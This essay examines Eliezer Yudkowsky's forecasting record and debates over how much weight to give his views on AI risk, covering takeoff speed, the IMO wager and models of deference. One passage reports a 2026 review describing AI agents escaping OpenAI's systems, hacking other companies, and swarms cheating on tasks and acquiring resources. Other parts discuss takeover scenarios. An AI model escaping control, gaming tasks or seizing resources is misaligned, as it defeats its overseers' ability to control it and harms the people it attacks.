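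Yudkowsky also expected AI to speed up its own development, and here his record looks better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The feedback loop therefore seems to be real, but so far the pace has only about doubled, at one very well-funded company. That is far from an AI that pulls far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks.

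We still don't know whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress. Garfinkel's critics objected that he wrote as if researchers agreed on a gradual takeoff, and he later clarified that he was not claiming a consensus. A "gradual" takeoff can also be quite fast. One of those critics estimated that Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human to far superhuman ability in weeks or months, Christiano in a few years and Hanson in decades, though Christiano thought his own view was closer to Hanson's than this suggested. In November 2026, Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195* that Christiano had warned on a podcast of very rapid progress, with superintelligent AI researchers possible within a year. A person could accept that warning and still think Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that a small project in a basement could build such powerful AI.

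### Two arguments he may have oversold

Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel's fourth example is that Yudkowsky's arguments at the time didn't justify so high a figure. Roughly, Yudkowsky argued that an AI can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that instrumental convergence would lead it to seek resources, including the atoms humans are made of. He also argued that it may become far more capable very quickly. Together, these claims imply that an AI with slightly wrong goals could overpower everyone before anyone had time to correct it.

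Garfinkel thinks the case for doom depended heavily on the speed of takeoff. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on Yudkowsky, spends two chapters on a fast takeoff before turning to an AI's goals. The critic who had defended the young Yudkowsky replied that it hardly matters whether takeoff lasts a week or a year, because people would be in deep trouble either way. He put the chance of doom above 50%, so he thought Yudkowsky had been underconfident.

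Garfinkel later narrowed his complaint and now says that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or middle 2000s, because its advocates had not yet dealt with several arguments for a slower one. That is plausible, but unreasonable confidence isn't a failed prediction. Readers would have to judge the argument for doom before counting this example against Yudkowsky, and a newcomer who could do that would have less need to defer to anyone.

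The fifth example, coherence arguments, has the same problem. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score it gives to outcomes. Yudkowsky made an argument of this sort central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk. The argument is that a very capable AI won't let itself lose money this way, so it will behave like a single-minded maximiser.

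Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. A robot that only twitches is maximising a function that rewards twitching. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that an AI will pursue the kind of goal that makes it dangerous. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never rested the case on the theorem alone, and that the real argument is that competition puts systems that waste resources at a disadvantage. After reading these replies, Garfinkel said he would add caveats to the example or perhaps drop it.

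### Has he faced the misses?

Garfinkel's sixth example is that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account, as far as Garfinkel knew, and wrote as if he thought his record was very good. Yudkowsky had disowned his early work, but mainly because he had failed to see how hard it would be to make AI safe.

Yudkowsky had in fact brought up his early forecasts where few would look, in an imaginary dialogue from December 2021. It concerns "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who in 1999 predicted superintelligence in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. Yudkowsky says the young man was plainly wrong and noticed it, at a time when almost nobody put probability distributions on such forecasts. But he refuses to conclude from his own early mistake that nobody else can do better. Although this is a real admission of error, he doesn't say why readers should trust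 his second forecast of doom more than his first, which is what Garfinkel wanted to know.

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 (2022) had complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky hardly had a record at all. Yudkowsky had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for being slow to see what was coming in AI, but had posted no forecasts there himself. Jotto999 says a record needs forecasts that are made in advance, worded so that the outcome can't be disputed, given probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had explained elsewhere that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and that he thought dates for advanced AI were bad for people's mental health.

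Yudkowsky replied in the comments and claimed one success. In April 2022 he had sarcastically asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. He said this implied that its date for AI would move closer again, and it did within a month. Another commenter was unimpressed, arguing that the forecast fluctuates so much that a five-year move in either direction was likely within three years. The date then went from 2036 to 2043 and back to 2038.

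Yudkowsky made few formal bets. In 2022 a public registry listed two losses and no wins for him. One person also recalled, in his favour, that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year.

### The Olympiad wager

One forecast meets most of Jotto999's conditions. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano (2022) set down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with only credibility at stake. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

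Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit means that one person's forecast gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other's did. The two possible results were

gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad problems, exactly the threshold for gold. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was set to resolve to yes once either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged such a result. Christiano confirmed it, and the market resolved to yes.

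So Yudkowsky won, and his 16% was higher than either group's median in the 2022 tournament, but he too had thought a gold unlikely. One commenter on the wager guessed in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and Christiano found that plausible. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance of success. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the medals partly to the year's selection of problems. The five that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

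Christiano had said beforehand that the wager mostly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and that it bore little on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky. He had looked for a sharper test, but they couldn't find one that would resolve in time. But he also said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a much bigger concession to Yudkowsky's view than the one bit.

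In 2025, Yudkowsky attacked more moderate researchers for beliefs he called "nuts in retrospect". One of his targets was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. In 2021, Yudkowsky had said only that his own median seemed to fall "well before 2050", which a sympathetic reader took to mean about 2040. On that reading, he gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, twice the roughly 25% in Cotra's report. If it does arrive by then, he would deserve credit for the higher probability, but a twofold difference hardly justifies calling Cotra's forecast nuts.

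### What he predicts now

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is Yudkowsky's current forecast. A profile in DT Next quotes the full claim that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development before that happens.

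This claim is bolder than the one from 1999 because it allows practically no exceptions, but safer because it gives no date, so it has no deadline to miss, as the earlier claim did in 2010. It could still be proved wrong if somebody builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people survive, but if it is correct, nobody will be alive to confirm it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book's publication. It describes AI agents that learned to do hours of a programmer's work, then agents that got out of OpenAI's systems in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes swarms of agents that worked together during the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

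These events support the general warning that capable AI may do things its makers never wanted. They fit the 2008 basement scenario less well, because in that scenario people see very little until one system is already beyond anyone's control. The failures that Yudkowsky and colleagues describe built up over several months, and although OpenAI did not admit them until the end of July, they came to light while people could still respond.

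## Does a mixed record mean he should get less weight?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, agreed with Garfinkel that many people give Yudkowsky's views too much weight. But Garfinkel also concluded that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other smart person who has spent time on AI risk, and Ngo called this transparently false. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's rivals have no embarrassing record because they never made a big claim that could fail. Opening a new field is very different from forecasting next year's events, and Ngo expects even the best pioneers to make some bold errors.

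Ngo also disagreed about what deference is for. There are far more ideas about AI than anyone could examine, so he thinks we defer mainly to find out which ones to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less. He suspects that hindsight makes the arguments for AI risk look easy to invent, and that most of Yudkowsky's readers would have said many sillier things in Yudkowsky's position.

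Scoring people on their stated credences also favours those who say little, and those who report an all-things-considered credence, which takes other people's views into account, instead of a personal one. If no catastrophe happens, Hinton's all-things-considered 10 to 20% will score better than his personal 50%, though both figures come from the same understanding of AI.

Garfinkel did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but he thinks originality is separate from reliability. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously, for example, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the theory. Being early can also be a sign of overconfidence, because people who become convinced before the evidence justifies it will be early whenever they are right. Garfinkel gives some credit to people who took AI risk seriously only later, such as the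 funder Holden Karnofsky, who first dismissed it and then wrote an analysis of why he had. All else equal, Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, and he later conceded that his post had not done enough to show that Yudkowsky's errors cancel this advantage.

He was less willing to give way on probabilities. By 2022, his audience already took AI risk seriously but disagreed about how large it was. A funder or a student choosing a career needs to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

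Ngo thought the effective altruism movement's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade outweighed all of Garfinkel's examples. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety. Its shift is weak evidence if its members moved because they were deferring to Yudkowsky. Christiano had just published a list of his agreements with Yudkowsky, which is better evidence because he had argued with Yudkowsky for years and disagreed with him about a great deal else.

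Another participant proposed a compromise. He thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, and had stayed in the top ten since, but had always been overconfident. He therefore suggested that people move towards Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them, and think "we're probably doomed" rather than "99%". That seems sensible, but it leaves open how far to move.

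### Ten thousand or two?

Rohin Shah told Ngo that his view of deference suited researchers, whose job is to find new ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. Suppose a funder is considering whether to move nearly all its pandemic money to AI. Preventing a pandemic from killing everyone only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so the funder should multiply the value of that work by the chance of surviving AI:

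99.99% chance of AI doom: value × 0.0001, a 10,000-fold cut

50% chance of AI doom: value × 0.5, a twofold cut

Shah had heard only second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was something like the first, 99.99%, and Shah's own was below the second. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky gave such numbers for doom "without miracles", assuming that none of his own claims were too pessimistic. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's overall credence was about 95%, which would make the cut twentyfold.

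Ngo replied that he wasn't asking anyone to adopt Yudkowsky's credences as they stood. He would correct them for overconfidence and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight. One of Shah's other examples was an organisation to give Yudkowsky more energy and better project management. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would rate this about a thousand times as important as all other alignment work, while he himself would rate it ten to a hundred times less important. Ngo said its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else in the field gives them 10%, as Ngo then did. Halve the 90%, give the result 30% of the weight, and give the 10% view the rest:

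0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

Someone who ignored Yudkowsky would have 0.10, so deferring to him only about doubles the value of the organisation.

Shah thought this was a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that the advocates of deworming children are right, and a friend thinks there is a 50% chance. By Ngo's method, the two of you could disagree about the value of a deworming charity by a factor of only 1.4. Shah is right that something is missing, because the chance that people are right doesn't tell you how much good their project would do if they were. If the organisation would be worth a thousand times the alternative, even a 10% chance of that would justify funding it.

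But Shah's factor of 10,000 applies only to someone who defers to Yudkowsky completely. A funder who gives 30% weight to the 99.99% and 70% to a credence of 50% would put the chance of surviving AI at about 35%. Pandemic work would then keep 70% of the value it has on the 50% view alone. Pooling the odds with the same weights gives only a 6% chance of survival, and pandemic work would keep about an eighth of its value. So the choice of averaging rule could decide where most of the money goes, though it looked like a technicality when the peers were at 1% and 90%.

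### Deferring to advice instead of estimates

Ngo turned out to want to take each worldview whole, work out what it recommends, and look for a compromise between the recommendations, rather than average probabilities. Someone who defers to Yudkowsky in this way wouldn't necessarily move the pandemic money to AI, because Yudkowsky also thinks that more money for AI safety would achieve little. When teaching promising researchers, they might spend some of the time on his ideas. Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky would also welcome some expensive projects, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments. Ngo was happy to fund those, provided other people thought they would do little harm.

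Shah restated the proposal as a procedure: choose a panel of people, give each a weight, and divide your resources among their recommended plans in proportion to the weights. Ngo accepted this with some changes. But Shah noted that the weights then matter a great deal, since cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of your resources. Bargaining stops the plans from undermining each other, but it doesn't create more money. Ngo answered that extra money made little difference to alignment, because in 2022 the field didn't know how to spend it. Shah replied that people matter too. An organiser who raises the share of newcomers sent to train at Yudkowsky's institute from 10% to 20% changes which research will get done. Shah seems right on this point, and Garfinkel's post was about how much weight to give Yudkowsky.

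Ngo set out the full theory a month later, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). His main example is a student thinking of applying to MIT. Suppose, to add numbers to his example, that one adviser gives the student a 90% chance of getting in but only a 10% chance of being happy there, while another gives 10% for getting in and 90% for being happy. Both put the chance of getting in and being happy at 9%, and both would advise against spending much effort on the application. If the student averages their answers to each question, both averages are 50%, and the chance of getting in and being happy comes to 25%, well above the 9% that each adviser estimates.

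Ngo suggests imagining a parliament instead. Each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the worldview's weight, and delegates trade influence over decisions they care little about for influence over those they care about most. This avoids the student's mistake and stops any one delegate from winning every vote by claiming astronomical stakes, as could happen if you added up everyone's estimates of expected value.

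Weights in the parliament should depend on how good a worldview's advice is, which may have little to do with how accurate its predictions are. A person who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but may miss the one extreme claim that mattered. Ngo also imagines a futurist who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but thinks individuals can't change anything and so has no useful advice. Overconfidence may do little damage, because someone who gives advanced nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within ten years will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 50%.

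That is a good defence of some of Yudkowsky's advice, such as his early call for alignment research, which makes sense at a 5% risk as well as at 95%. It works less well for his present advice to stop AI development. If superintelligence is practically certain to kill everyone, stopping is worth almost any sacrifice, but at 5% a person who expects great benefits from AI might carry on more carefully. Whether to stop depends largely on the probability, so his calibration matters here.

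Evidence about advice is also scarce. A worldview may have recommendations for a dozen careers, and you only try one. Ngo accepts that in practice we will mostly judge people by their predictions, but he would look for predictions that were novel and right in direction rather than precisely calibrated. He and Shah had already tried scoring different kinds of evidence out of ten for how well they correlate with the value of following someone in future. Ngo gave 5 to the coherence of a worldview and 2 to calibrated credences. Shah gave 2 to coherence, 3 to stated beliefs and 7 to the results of past advice, but he gave those results only 1 for how easy they are to judge.

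Ngo thought Yudkowsky's main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier, which both men considered good. But Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the subject as crazy stuff from Yudkowsky, and he wasn't sure how many alignment researchers would have arrived without him. Wei Dai's reply to *The problem of graceful deference* is also awkward for Ngo. Dai thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining the strategic background, but that people were wrong to trust his choice of strategy as well. For example, Yudkowsky's institute tried to win the race to superhuman AI with a small team that also had to make it safe, and Dai says he argued against this at the time. If Dai is right, judging Yudkowsky by his advice could mean giving him less weight.

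The parliament is harder to apply to choices that have no halfway point. Money is easy to divide, and a delegate with half of it can buy what matters most first, so half the money often achieves more than half of what the delegate wants. But another participant in the 2022 exchange noted that in AI and nuclear policy, people often push the same variable in opposite directions, with high stakes on both sides. Ngo thinks real decisions usually offer enough options for a compromise.

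A harder problem is that good bargaining requires delegates who understand one another, but people defer because they don't understand the views well enough to combine them. Delegates who did understand each other might also make threats. Ngo admits that he has no formal rule for reaching a fair compromise and relies on people having a decent intuitive sense of one.

### When everyone copies

So far the question has been what one person should do. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated what happens when a whole crowd defers. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a mixture of the average guess so far and their own observation:

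guess = D × (average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

The higher D, the share of deference, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. For individuals, the best level was about 78%, if everyone adopted it. If the others defer less than that, each person does best to copy the average outright, which gives those who come later no new information. The commenter compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, and the commenter had not published the simulations.

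Suppose a hundred people guess in turn, and everyone after the first gives 78% weight to the average of the earlier guesses. The hundredth person's typical error is about 38% of what it would have been without copying, so deferring helped that person. But the average of all hundred guesses has a typical error of about 40% of one unaided guess, against 10% if nobody had copied, and the first person's observation still makes up 39% of that average. If everybody had followed Lewis's advice to report their personal credence in public, announcing only what they saw and using the average privately, the hundredth person could have had the 10% error too.

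Yudkowsky was among the first to speak about AI risk. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that deference to him led the whole field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build superhuman AI. A sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds that people who defer miss the motivation that comes with working something out for themselves. Ngo thinks his parliament would help, because people who consult many worldviews have a reason to develop and explain their own instead of announcing an average. *Ingroup Deference* argues that, to a first approximation, effective altruists shouldn't defer to each other any more than to anyone else on questions without a consensus.

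Even people who defer to nobody can be misled by which arguments happen to reach them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has worked as hard on the case against. People who find the danger absurd seldom make a career of arguing against it. Each doubter therefore raises a single objection of their own and loses the argument to someone with a practised answer, but nobody weighs all the doubters' objections together. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, because Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents.

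As that forecaster acknowledged, the same imbalance exists between defenders of evolution and creationists, so it can't show that the better-defended side is wrong. But it does make winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it seems. The imbalance also counts against Ngo's view of what deference is for, because if we rely on others to tell us which ideas deserve attention, we inherit any bias that affected which ideas they developed. It is probably smaller now that prominent researchers such as LeCun argue the other side in public.

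### Deferring to insiders, or to nobody

In a more recent argument about superforecasters, one critic listed four things that would justify deferring to someone: a good record on the exact subject, a field that reliably weeds out people who are wrong, arguments that keep holding up when checked, or much greater intelligence combined with honesty. The critic thought superforecasters failed on all four on the subject of AI. An opponent replied that the test of arguments was partly circular, because the critic was using his own view of AI to decide whose arguments were sound. The opponent also doubted that a better record on AI benchmarks should count in favor of someone's broader worldview.

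Staff at AI companies see things that outsiders don't, which could be a reason to give their views more weight. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research tries to estimate this advantage. He asks how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a leading company. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the typical answer from the company staff he asked.

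The advantage used to be larger. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. Competition now makes companies release models sooner. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable secrets concern how companies train their models to behave safely and the problems that come up. Some employees told him that such information had moderately changed their view of the danger, and others said it hadn't mattered much.

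Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time, so he would learn far less from a job at an AI company than an ordinary newcomer would. But if his estimate is roughly right, insiders have no private evidence that settles how dangerous AI is. LeCun and Hubinger have both worked inside leading AI companies, and LeCun's figure for catastrophe is at least a thousand times lower than Hubinger's for extinction within a decade. Shlegeris expects the information gap between insiders and outsiders to widen if one company pulls far ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, since it would then have less reason to release its models quickly.

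A newcomer who reacts to all this by refusing to defer to anyone may end up less accurate. In the cow example, the hundredth person's error would be more than two and a half times as large as if they had copied. AI risk also involves many more questions than that example, and a reply to *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea* points out that nobody, however smart, has time to reach a well-considered view on everything important. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends picking one question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now.

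Wei Dai holds professionals to a higher standard. He thinks anyone who was going to spend a career on AI safety could have first become an expert on its strategic questions, instead of taking Yudkowsky's answers. The researcher who had deferred to Yudkowsky on decision theory replied that each of those questions could take a whole career. Even so, between about 2016 and 2019 the researcher told dozens of newcomers to the field to stop trying so hard to defer.
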